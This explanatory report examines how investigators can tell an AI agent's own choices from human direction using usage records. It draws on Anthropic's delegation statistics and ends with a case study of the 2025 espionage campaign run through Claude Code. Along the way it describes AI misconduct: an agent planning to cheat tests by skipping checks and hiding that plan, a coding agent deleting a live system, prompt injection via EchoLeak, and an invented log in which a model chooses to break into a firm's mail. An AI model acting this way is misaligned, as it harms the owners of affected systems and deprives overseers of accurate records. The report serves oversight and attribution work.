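# Telling an AI model's own initiative from human direction in usage records

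## What usage records contain and what counts as a model's own initiative

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads its instructions, calls a tool such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result, and repeats until it finishes the task or something stops it. Nearly every pass through the loop leaves a trace, such as a stored prompt, a logged command or a timestamp. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" for any record that the use of an AI system generates, and "usage record" means the same thing. When an agent does harm, investigators use these records to learn whether a person told it to or the model chose the act itself. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lists such investigations as a basic part of controlling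 AI, alongside audits before release and monitoring during use.

Whether an AI agent acted on its own initiative matters a great deal when the harm crosses a border between rival states. Suppose an agent breaks into a ministry's network, and investigators trace the agent to an account in a hostile country. They would need to determine whether that country's government directed the agent or the agent chose the ministry itself while working on something else.

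*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which RAND, an American policy research organisation, put a version of this problem to current and former US officials and to analysts in 2025. The players acted as senior national security officials after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the first half, nobody told them who was behind it. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent had, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. The players said a government could hardly do all of these in the same week. They also wanted a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack.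 They learned who or what was responsible in the second half, but real investigators would have to work that out from records.

### What a record can hold

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what an investigator would want. Their ideal activity log covers every input and output of the agent, including those of the scaffolding, the ordinary software around the model that assembles its prompts and runs its tools. They match each item to the kinds of cause it can help to identify. User prompts and outside material, such as web pages, bear only on the circumstances of the run. The model's reasoning, its actions and the timestamps bear on the circumstances, on the design of the system and on the agent's mistakes alike. For the narrower question of who chose an act, the main items work roughly like this:

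| Item | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Operator instructions | The role, limits and standing aims that someone set before the run | A vague instruction leaves most choices open |
| User messages | What a person asked for, and when | Software can submit a message too |
| Tool calls and their results | What the agent did, and what it had just read | An act does not reveal its reason |
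| Permission decisions | Whether a person or a rule let an action through | One early "yes" can cover many later actions |
| Subagent launches | Which agent started which, and with what task | The subagent's instructions come from a model |
| Timestamps | How long after a human message the act came | Timers and scripts also run at odd hours |
| Written reasoning | Aims and plans, often before any outside act | The text may not match the process behind the act |
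| Account data | Whose login stands behind the run | People share, steal and invent accounts |

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, gives each prompt an identifier and attaches it to every model request, command and result until the next prompt. If the agent starts a subagent, the detailed trace nests the subagent's actions under the tool call that launched it. An investigator can therefore trace a harmful command back to the prompt that triggered it. Anthropic advertises the same identifier in Cowork, its agent for office work, as a way to reconstruct everything the model did in response to one input.

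The message at the end of that trail may not come from a person, because Claude Code writes a prompt entry for every prompt, "including on turns Claude Code starts on its own". Each permission entry carries a label for the source of the decision. The label "config" covers a company policy, a rule in the user's settings, and a grant the user made earlier in the session, and the entry does not indicate which applied. Another label normally means that someone picked "Yes" at a prompt. In sessions that run without an interactive window, though, every later action that matches the first "Yes" carries the same label, so a hundred apparent approvals may come from one choice. Claude Code can also count the time a person spends typing and reading separately from the time the software spends working, which gives a rough idea of whether anyone was there.

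*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends reading a model's written reasoning because intent often appears there before it shows in any outside action. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI agent that wrote out its plan to cheat a test by skipping the checks on its code. They also caution that the reasoning a model writes is not always the reasoning that produces its answer, and that when developers penalise a model in training for writing about cheating, it can learn to leave the plan out of the text and cheat anyway. A written plan is good evidence that the model had it, but the absence of one is little evidence that it had no plan.

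### Three vantage points

No single party normally holds the whole record. An outsider, such as the victim, sees effects like a login, a burst of requests, a network address, and which files were opened and when. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 14 practitioners about detecting AI systems outside human control, sorts an agent's traces into open, semi-open and closed ones, and the richest are closed. How much an outsider can see depends on where the agent runs. An agent like Claude Code works on the operator's machine but sends its reasoning work to the developer's servers, so anyone who can observe the network can in principle see that contact, though thousands of ordinary programmers produce the same traffic. An agent that runs entirely on its owner's hardware, using a downloaded model, shows an outsider almost nothing until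 it accesses someone else's system.

Public sources do little to fill the gap, because incident databases draw on news reports and voluntary submissions and so lack the prompts and reasoning. The RAND players had the same problem and noted that the government would depend on whatever the owners of affected networks chose to hand over. Even public acts, such as posts on a website, are hard for outsiders to attribute. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behind the Prompt* that no outsider can classify a single post as the agent's own or its owner's.

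At least for tools like Claude Code, the agent program runs on the operator's machine, which can hold the operator instructions, the user's messages, the commands, the files and the permission decisions. Claude Code exports monitoring data only if someone turns the feature on, and even then it leaves out the text of prompts and the details of commands unless the administrator asks for them. It always strips the model's reasoning from these exports. Anthropic's Cowork likewise sends only metadata by default, though that metadata includes the paths of the user's connected folders and, for customers who buy directly from Anthropic, the user's email address. The address does not always identify the person who made a request, because when staff call on Claude from a shared workplace channel, it works under the organisation's common identity. Anthropic warns administrators against using the user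 fields to work out who made such a request.

Operators have another advantage over investigators because they own the evidence. Bollinger and colleagues point out that operating system records are hard for an agent to tamper with. However, an operator with something to hide can wipe the disk.

The model runs on the developer's servers, so every prompt, every tool result returned to the model and every line of reasoning passes through them. The developer can also see which account pays for the run and compare it with all the others, which neither the victim nor the operator can do. It can't see what never reaches the model, such as whether a person or a rule accepted a command. If the agent is part of another company's product, that company holds the combined record of its customers' use, and each customer gets a filtered view of its own.

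How long the developer keeps these records is a commercial matter as well as a safety one, and the terms changed in 2026. In June, Anthropic kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for at least 30 days and then deleted them, unless a safety investigation or the law required otherwise. Business customers objected, and Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the company backed away from the requirement in September. Its new scheme, being phased in from autumn 2026, keeps the automated safety monitoring but lets customers hold the retained data in cloud storage that they control. An investigator would then have to ask the customer for the data, which is a problem if the customer is the suspect.

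Other arrangements leave even fewer records. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a zero-retention option under which the company does not store prompts or responses after returning the response, though the same page sets a default retention period of six years for transcripts of certain business users' sessions. When a customer uses a model through Amazon's cloud, the model's developer may never receive a record. AWS's *Data retention* describes a mode in which Amazon neither stores the requests and responses nor shares them with the developer.

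### Four levels of choice

People direct agents to varying degrees, so even with a complete record you can't sort acts neatly into those a human ordered and those the machine chose. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a continuum from "be helpful" to dictating the exact text of a post and the hour it should appear. Most instructions fall in between, settling some things and leaving others open. It helps to ask about four separate choices.

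- The goal is the outcome that the agent pursues.
- The target is whom or what the act falls on: which company, which server, whose mail.
- The method is the way the agent goes about it, for instance a guessed password, a deceptive message or a polite request.
- A step is one action within the method, such as a single command.

A person or the model may have made each of these choices. The model acts on its own initiative at a given level when it makes the choice at that level and no person requested or approved it. Any claim about initiative has to include the level, because "the agent acted on its own" can mean that it picked the order of its commands, which is routine, or that it adopted a goal nobody gave it, which would be far more alarming.

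Standing permissions are the hard case for this definition. When an operator writes "do whatever you need to" and goes home, the operator approves acts in general but doesn't choose any of them. If that counted as direction, every act of a loosely instructed agent would be a human's act, and the distinction would be useless. It is better to record that the model chose the target and that a person gave it the freedom to do so. The person may well be responsible for the result, but that is a separate question.

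*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, finds several older scales for describing an agent's independence. Some grade how well the agent performs tasks, others grade the agent's role, and one grades the role left to the user. That last scale comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement and names five roles for the user. The paper illustrates these roles by giving one agent the same request five times, to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

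As *operator*, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked. ("Operator" here means the person who drives the work, but in most writing on agents it means whoever sets the agent up and starts it.) As *collaborator*, the user draws up a plan and divides the work with the agent, and can take over the agent's part at any moment. As *consultant*, the user comments on the agent's plan and answers its questions but no longer does the work. As *approver*, the user sees the plan without being asked about it, and the agent comes back only for a password, a key or a sign-off on something consequential. As *observer*, the user can watch the activity log and press an emergency stop.

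A role describes how a product is meant to work, while the four levels of choice apply to single acts within a session. An investigator can use the role to form a first expectation. An agent built for an approver will usually have picked its own targets and methods, while one built for a collaborator will usually have a human edit somewhere in its plan. But the role cannot settle a particular case. Feng and colleagues worry that bored approvers will rubber-stamp whatever appears, and the record would look the same as if they had considered the request.

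Their scale also has no level at the top for an agent that pursues a goal nobody requested. In all five examples the user supplies the request, and they define a user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. When one agent instructs another, the second therefore has a "user" and a clear order, even if no person made the choice. An investigator has to follow the chain of launches back to the first human message.

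### An invented session

The following log is made up, but real records contain the same kinds of entries. An official in one country wants to know a neighbouring country's position before a negotiation over gas prices.

| Time | Entry | Who chose |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:02 | Operator instructions load: work without stopping for questions, use any available tool | A person sets the conditions |
| 09:01:10 | User message: find out what price the neighbouring ministry will offer | Goal: the person |
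| 09:01:31 | Written reasoning: the ministry looks well defended, but three consultancies that advise it may hold the draft | Target: the model narrows it down |
| 09:02:05 | Launch of three subagents, one for each consultancy | Method: the model |
| 09:11:18 | Tool result: one subagent has found a leaked password for a consultancy in a third country | Nobody: a fact from outside |
| 09:11:52 | Written reasoning: this consultancy is the easiest way in | Target: the model |
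| 09:12:03 | Permission decision: accept, under an automatic rule | No person considers this action |
| 09:12:04 | Tool call: sign in to the consultancy's mail with the password | Method and step: the model |
| 09:19:27 | Reply to the user: the draft price, and where it came from | Step: the model |
| 09:26:40 | User message: good, now fetch the rest of that folder | Target, from now on: the person |

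The official's government set the goal but did not choose the consultancy, or even the country that now has a grievance. The official could truthfully say that nobody ordered a break-in at that firm, but it would still be false to say that the agent acted alone.

In the last entry, the official has read where the price came from and asks for more. From then on, the target and the use of the stolen password come from the official as much as from the model. That approval does not cover the sign-in at 09:12:04, which no person had asked for or knew about at the time.

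The model may have had less freedom than the right-hand column suggests. A ministry's secret price is not public, so a person who asks for it is perhaps implicitly asking for theft. The levels are therefore not independent, since a narrow enough goal can leave only one method. Still, the record gives some reason to treat the method as the model's choice. The model's reasoning went straight to whose defences were weakest, without trying public sources or asking the user anything. Another model might have reported that it could not find the figure.

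The consultancy sees a sign-in with a valid password at 09:12:04 and someone reading mail, just as it would if a person had done it. The operator's machine may hold everything in the table, but an export like Claude Code's would omit both pieces of reasoning, including the point at which the model chose its victim. The developer has the reasoning, the messages and the subagents' work. If it stores only prompts and outputs, it lacks the entry at 09:12:03 and cannot tell whether the official was at the keyboard and clicked "accept", which would have made the choice of target a joint one.

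### What only looks like initiative

An agent can act without a human message and still be doing what a person arranged. The simplest case is a heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent at set intervals to check its mail or look for new work. The record then shows activity at four in the morning with nobody logged in and, in software like Claude Code, possibly a prompt entry that no one typed. Regularly spaced activity points to a timer, and the setting itself usually remains on the operator's machine. Whether the model acted on its own initiative then depends on what the person told the agent to do on waking. If the instruction was "post the weather", the four o'clock post is automation. If it was "do something useful", the timer explains only when the agent acted, and the model chose what to do. Round-the-clock activity proves little in either direction, and Bollinger and colleagues rate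 it a weak sign because it is easy to imitate.

When a model follows instructions planted by a third party, a person did direct the act, but that person was not the user. In this technique, called prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in an email or web page for an agent to read. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Researchers showed that a malicious email could lead Copilot to reveal private data without any action by the user, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. To the mailbox owner, such a leak would look like the assistant's own misconduct. The evidence would be in what the agent read just before it acted, so the tool results matter as much as the tool calls. With those records and the model's reasoning, an investigator could also see whether the model mistook the hidden text for the user's wishes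 or recognised that it came from someone else and complied anyway. Prompt injection is also a worrying possibility between states, because a third country could plant text that sends one rival's agent into the other's network.

Error is the hardest thing to separate from a model's own initiative. Ezell and colleagues divide an agent's mistakes into failures to notice something, to understand it, to decide well, and to carry out the decision. If an agent deletes a stranger's files because it mistyped a path, it never chose that target. If it believed the files were its user's, it chose the target under a false belief, which may be stated in its reasoning. If it knew whose files they were and deleted them to free up space, its only mistake was perhaps one of judgement, and the choice of target was its own initiative.

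Real cases can be harder to classify. Bollinger and colleagues describe a December 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. A coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug concluded that the most efficient solution was to delete the live system and rebuild it, which took a service down for 13 hours. People had chosen the goal and the target, but the model chose the method, so by the definition above the deletion was its own initiative unless someone had approved it. The same act could also have been a mistake, if the agent took the live system for a test copy or expected the rebuild to take a minute. Telling which it was requires the agent's reasoning and a list of what it had read, and the people affected by an outage can't see either.

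## How much people delegate: Anthropic's measurements of coding sessions

An investigator who finds that an agent worked for forty minutes without a message from anyone needs to know whether that is unusual. The answer depends on how much work people ordinarily delegate, which developers can measure across all their customers. Anthropic has published several sets of figures on this, mostly about Claude Code.

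### Where the figures come from

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and the public API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. Because Anthropic makes Claude Code, it could follow sessions from the first prompt to the last and time every turn. The API data covers thousands of customers, but the requests arrive separately, and Anthropic cannot reliably tell which ones belong to the same run. It therefore sampled 998,481 individual tool calls and examined each with its accompanying operator instructions and conversation.

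A developer can have every request an agent made without knowing which ones belong together, at least when the agent runs on another company's software. Someone investigating a single suspect account could probably link many of the requests by hand. But the records would still omit any review by the customer's own staff, so the agent may look more independent than it is.

For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers could not read the conversations. They used a tool, then called Clio and now Anthropic Insights, that has Claude read them instead. A researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for every conversation, and the researcher sees only categories and the percentage of conversations in each, as Anthropic (2026) explained when it let three outside research groups try the tool. A badly worded question can lead Claude to put conversations in the wrong category, and such errors are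 hard to catch when nobody can check the text.

In the February study, the estimates of whether a person was involved in a tool call depend on Claude's judgement, but the timings do not. Anthropic checked some of these estimates by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For instance, an agent that moderates posts handles text that people wrote, but none of them is steering it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimate that 73% of calls had a human in the loop as an upper bound.

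The tool also drops any category with too few calls or customers. This protects privacy, but it also means one customer's agent could do something very strange without appearing in the results. The figures help show what normal delegation looks like, but they can't show how rare abnormal delegation is.

### How long agents work alone

Anthropic timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, stopped to ask a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes.

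Turn length rose smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out. If the models' growing abilities had been the only cause, each release should have produced a jump. Anthropic suggests that experienced users were also coming to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious tasks. Turn length therefore partly measures how much autonomy people give the agent, but only roughly, since a faster model finishes sooner and several subagents working in parallel can do hours of work in a few minutes.

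Stanford researchers found a similar range in public data. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to share their logs. In the September 2026 version, the median Claude Code turn took about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. These programmers are early adopters and may not be typical.

People who run several agents at once go far beyond this. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, added up the running time of all the turns that each user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, started in a day. On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee's total was 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, the equivalent of three agents running around the clock. Such use was much rarer outside the company, where about two-thirds of business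 users never had two turns running at the same time in the week the researchers examined. At OpenAI, an account with 71 hours of activity in one day could belong to an engineer who uses Codex heavily, though it might look like a stolen login or a machine out of control.

Much of the most autonomous work is routine. Anthropic had Claude score API calls for autonomy from 1 to 10, with high scores for agents that seemed to operate without explicit human instructions. System health checks triggered by a heartbeat averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. A group of calls that involved credential theft disguised as ordinary development scored 8.3 for autonomy. Anthropic believes many calls of this sort were security tests, but it could not confirm this from the calls themselves.

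### Approvals and interruptions

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could switch to full auto-approval, which lets every action through without asking. In the February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions, which suggests they were still paying attention.

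Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users supervise differently. A newcomer who approves each command can refuse it beforehand, so they seldom need to stop Claude midway. An experienced user lets Claude run and steps in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction however they are supervised.

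A log without approvals is therefore poor evidence that nobody was directing the agent. The direction may be in the first prompt, in a settings file or in a correction halfway through. Programmers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) described oversight that begins before the agent runs, such as planning the task with it and listing commands it may not use.

Missing approvals have meant even less since August 14, 2026, when new Claude Code sessions for individual and team customers began to start in a mode where an automatic check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A September session with no human approvals may just have used the default settings. Even before the change, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

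Even the approvals that appear in a log are weaker evidence than they look. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the share of permission prompts that users approve at 93% in March, and the figure was 97% by August. To test how closely people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, and about 5% refused after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have been more careless than people at work, and Anthropic was arguing for automatic checks. Even so, the result supports Feng and colleagues' concern that approvers will rubber-stamp requests.

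Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. A user's approval of a plan that names the target is therefore much better evidence of human direction than the approval of fifty commands.

Claude can also return a choice to the user by stopping to ask. Anthropic found that it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of cases it stopped to let the user choose between approaches, which leaves an unusually clear record of who decided. But Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification less often than users interrupted it, in only about 3% of turns compared with 3.5% to 5.2%. The two studies covered different groups of users, and their disagreement is a reason not to assume that an agent in doubt would have asked.

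Many users object only after the agent has finished. In the Stanford data, they corrected or rejected Claude's work, or reported a failure, after roughly 46% of prompts. Even so, a user who doesn't object to a harmful act may not have accepted it, because they may never have read about it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the work week.

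### Who plans and who executes

Timings and approvals show when a person was involved but not what the person decided. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or the agent. It also sorted them into planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished) and execution (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

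On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Of the four levels of choice, people usually set the goal and Claude usually chose the steps. The scheme has no separate category for the target, and choices of method can fall under either planning or execution. The Stanford group that tried Anthropic's tool looked at a broader question and found, similarly, that people set the direction and Claude assisted in nearly three-quarters of conversations.

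Claude made about 30% of the planning decisions in ordinary sessions, so some initiative by the model is routine. Almost nobody would say that it had gone rogue in those sessions, so evidence that the model chose the approach does not by itself show that it went rogue.

The same study also measured how many actions each prompt led to. Claude rated each user's expertise at the task, and a prompt from a novice led to about five actions, while one from an expert led to about twelve. Someone who knows exactly what they want can write an instruction that keeps the agent working longer. But the longest chains, of around 16 actions, came in sessions where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. A long chain can therefore follow from either precise instructions or very little direction.

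The 70% may also overstate the human share. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts a coding agent and a realistic data analysis that ended in a policy recommendation. Four points in the analysis had two defensible options, and, without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

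The log of such a session would show an analyst making a choice, and asking the analyst afterwards might not correct the record. When the researchers asked participants for their reasons, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. The trial covered close calls, where either answer was reasonable, so it is weaker evidence about a user who tells an agent to break into a particular company.

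Anthropic's sessions also exclude non-interactive use, such as scripts that start Claude with nobody at the keyboard. The company describes this as a substantial share of activity. Such use probably involves the least human direction per action, so the division of labour there could be quite different.

### A base-rate example

Anthropic's figure is that about one in a thousand Claude Code turns lasts longer than 45 minutes, so a million turns would include about 1,000 long ones. The other numbers in this example are invented. If the model takes up a goal that nobody gave it in one turn out of 100,000, the million turns include ten of these runaway turns. An agent pursuing such a goal may have little reason to stop and report, so the example assumes that half of the runaway turns last more than 45 minutes. Five of the 1,000 long turns are then runaways, and an investigator who picks a long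 turn at random has a 0.5% chance of finding one.

The calculation is Bayes' rule:

share of long turns that are runaway = (share of all turns that are runaway × share of runaway turns that are long) ÷ share of all turns that are long

With the numbers above, the share of long turns that are runaways is 0.00001 × 0.5 ÷ 0.001 = 0.005, or 0.5%. A runaway turn is about 500 times as likely to be long as an ordinary one, but ordinary turns are so much more common that 995 of the 1,000 long turns are still delegated work. Even if every runaway turn were long, the share would only reach 1%. A search by length would also miss the five short runaways.

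The result depends heavily on how common runaway turns are, which nobody knows:

| Runaway turns | Number in a million turns | Number over 45 minutes | Share of all long turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |

Reading the transcripts helps far more than timing them. Suppose a reviewer compares the commands in each of the 1,000 long turns with what the user asked for. The reviewer recognises four of the five runaways and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary turns, or about ten. Four of the 14 flagged turns, or 29%, are then runaways. That is much higher than the 0.5% among all the long turns, but still too low to accuse a person or a model on the basis of a flag alone.

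Investigations usually start with a harm rather than a random turn, so the question is whether a person ordered the harm or the model chose it. Turn length may not help at all, because people with hostile aims can also delegate long tasks, as the operators of a 2025 espionage campaign did with Claude Code. If half of the harmful turns that people direct run past 45 minutes, and so do half of those in which the model acts on its own initiative, then knowing that a turn ran that long doesn't change the odds that a person ordered the harm.

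In May and June 2026, Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had already flagged and had a model grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. With the automatic check, the share was 2.4%. The post gives no matching figure for serious harm that users did request, so these numbers can't be used to calculate the odds that serious harm in a new case was unrequested.

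## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group of spies used the same Claude Code that programmers use to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts. It concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, which it labelled GTG-1002.

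Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as scanning networks, breaking in and sorting stolen data. In a shorter post accompanying the report, Anthropic put human involvement at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". At its busiest, the operation sent Claude thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than a person could type them. Anthropic called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention. These figures don't show who chose the targets, which a government would also want to know if one of its agencies was among them.

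### Who made each choice

Before any attack began, people built a software framework around Claude Code. It connected Claude to widely available security-testing tools, handed small jobs to subagents and tracked progress across sessions that could span several days. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called building the framework the hardest part of the system and said people had done it. After that, an operator entered a target and clicked a button.

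Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. According to its report, people and the model split the main choices roughly like this:

| Phase | What people chose | What the model chose |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | The goal, the organisation to attack and a cover story to tell Claude | Almost nothing |
| Reconnaissance | To have Claude map the target's systems | Which systems to examine and which looked valuable |
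| Finding a way in | Whether to go from testing to a real break-in | Which weakness to use, and how |
| Moving through the network | Whether to use stolen logins, and whether to enter especially sensitive systems | Which logins to try on which other systems |
| Collecting data | What to take away and keep | Where to search and which data had intelligence value |
| Writing up | Whether to pass the access on to other teams | What to record in the notes |

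People set the goal, and the model chose most of the methods and nearly all the steps. A person picked the organisation to attack, but Claude often picked the machine, account or database within its network. Anthropic describes the fourth phase of the campaign as "self-directed targeting based on discovered infrastructure". If the attackers read one employee's files and not another's, the model may well have made that choice.

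Anthropic staff returned to the case in June 2026 in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) and reached a similar view, summing up the division of labour as "Human intent, AI execution". They found that Claude decided what to probe next without waiting for the operator, and changed its approach when it encountered systems nobody had anticipated. The operator kept control of the final step of copying the data out.

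The approvals between phases seem to have been real decisions. Klein told CyberScoop that Claude listed what it found at a target and did not start testing for weaknesses until a person had reviewed the list. Technology Magazine (2026) repeats his examples of what operators typed at these points, including "Yes, continue" and "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" The second message suggests that the operator had read the output. Coding users who approve nearly every prompt leave much weaker evidence that they were paying attention.

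Even so, the approvals did not cover everything Claude did. In the report's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours, far longer than an ordinary Claude Code turn, and had already tested the weakness on the target before a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In the example of data theft, Claude downloaded a database to a "local system" before a person approved what to take, although it is unclear whose machine that was. For acts before an approval, the best evidence of human direction is the instruction that started the phase.

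The framework also determined some steps of the attack, which someone reading the records could easily attribute to Claude. Anthropic describes Claude in one passage as breaking the attack into tasks for its subagents, but in another it says the framework's own logic tracked the attack and controlled when to move between phases, while Claude carried out specific technical actions. If ordinary code determined that a search for weaknesses should follow network mapping, the person who wrote the code made that choice in advance. An investigator would need the framework itself, which the attackers held, to separate those choices from Claude's.

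### What the 80 to 90% measures

Anthropic has described the percentage in several ways. The report applies it to "tactical operations" and attributes 10 to 20% of "total effort" to people. The shorter post applies it to the whole campaign. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, defined it more clearly to Congress in December 2025. He wrote in testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026) that Claude automated 80 to 90% of the campaign's tasks, and that in the rest, people reviewed its output and directed it. He also gave a preliminary estimate that one operator using Claude could do the work of a ten-person team.

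The human share of tasks depends on what counts as a task. The report's example of a break-in lists 14 actions by Claude and two by a person, so the person's share is about 13%. The example of data theft lists nine and two, which makes 18%. Both fall within Anthropic's range of 10 to 20%, perhaps by chance. The person's share of the time in these examples is only about 3 to 5%, if the shortest human reviews went with the shortest stretches of model work and the longest with the longest. The person's share of individual commands would be smaller still.

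None of these measures reveals who controlled the operation, as an invented example makes clear. Suppose that an attack on one organisation takes 1,000 steps and that a person makes six of them. The person enters the target, then approves the search for weaknesses, the break-in, the use of stolen logins, the entry into a sensitive system and the selection of files to take. The person's share is 6 ÷ 1,000, or 0.6%. If the same person attacks 30 organisations this way, the totals are:

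| | Total | Made by the person | Person's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices of organisation | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Approvals between phases | 150 | 150 | 100% |
| All other steps | 29,820 | 0 | 0% |
| All steps | 30,000 | 180 | 0.6% |

The person takes 0.6% of the steps but chooses every victim. If the model were less efficient and needed 2,000 steps for each organisation, the person's share would fall to 0.3% without any loss of control. Conversely, a person might take 20% of the steps by correcting the model's notes all day while the model picked the victims.

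Anthropic's percentage probably also understates the human share of the whole operation, because the company could see only what passed through Claude. Its records would omit any meetings where the group chose targets, any work that later teams did with the access they received, and some of the checking of Claude's output. Graham testified that Claude's false results forced the operators to spend more time validating its claims, and they could do much of that without messaging Claude. It is also unclear whether the percentage includes the work of building the framework.

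### Signs of direction and signs of automation

Several traces suggested human direction, the first being the list of targets. Klein said the list closely matched what China's Ministry of State Security would have wanted. A model might choose one odd target by mistake or on its own initiative, but about 30 targets that fit one government's interests suggest that someone with those interests drew up the list. Graham's testimony that the targeting was consistent with the operators' instructions is more direct evidence, because Anthropic had the prompts.

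The false identities in the prompts may be even stronger evidence of intent. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing clients' defences. Someone who invents a cover story for an agent knows what the agent's work is really for. The story also affects how to judge Claude's choices. If Claude believed it, it chose its methods for what it took to be an authorised test, which is quite different from deciding to steal. Anthropic has not published Claude's written reasoning, so outsiders can't check whether the model had doubts and carried on anyway.

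The operators also hid the purpose of the work by dividing it. Graham described a network of many accounts, each running separate instances of Claude on pieces of the attacks. One piece might look like a routine security check, and a reviewer who read only that transcript would not find a crime or anyone ordering one. Only someone who can link the accounts, in practice the developer, can see the pattern.

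The group's working hours gave some further evidence that people were present. According to Klein, it mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and did nothing during a Chinese holiday. Graham added that it observed lunch breaks, which an agent running on its own would not need. But a timer could reproduce these hours, and a group that wanted to mislead investigators could keep another country's schedule. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group that wanted secrecy would probably have built its own system, and she suspected that the attackers wanted to be seen. Her suspicion remains speculation, but it is a reason to give the working hours less weight than the prompts.

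The speed and volume of requests point only to automation. Anthropic argued that the tempo proved "the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance", and it is right that nobody typed several requests per second. But 30 sessions that each send one request every ten seconds produce three requests per second, whoever chose the 30 targets, and an ordinary script can work faster than that without a model. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, places this campaign beside the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which AI agents under evaluation carried out from start to finish. Both ran at machine speed, so speed cannot distinguish a campaign with human-chosen targets from one without.

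Anthropic's post at first gave the request rate as thousands per second. A day later, the company corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Technology Magazine was still printing the wrong figure in January 2026. The original figure overstated the rate by a factor of hundreds or more, but correcting it does not affect conclusions about who directed the campaign.

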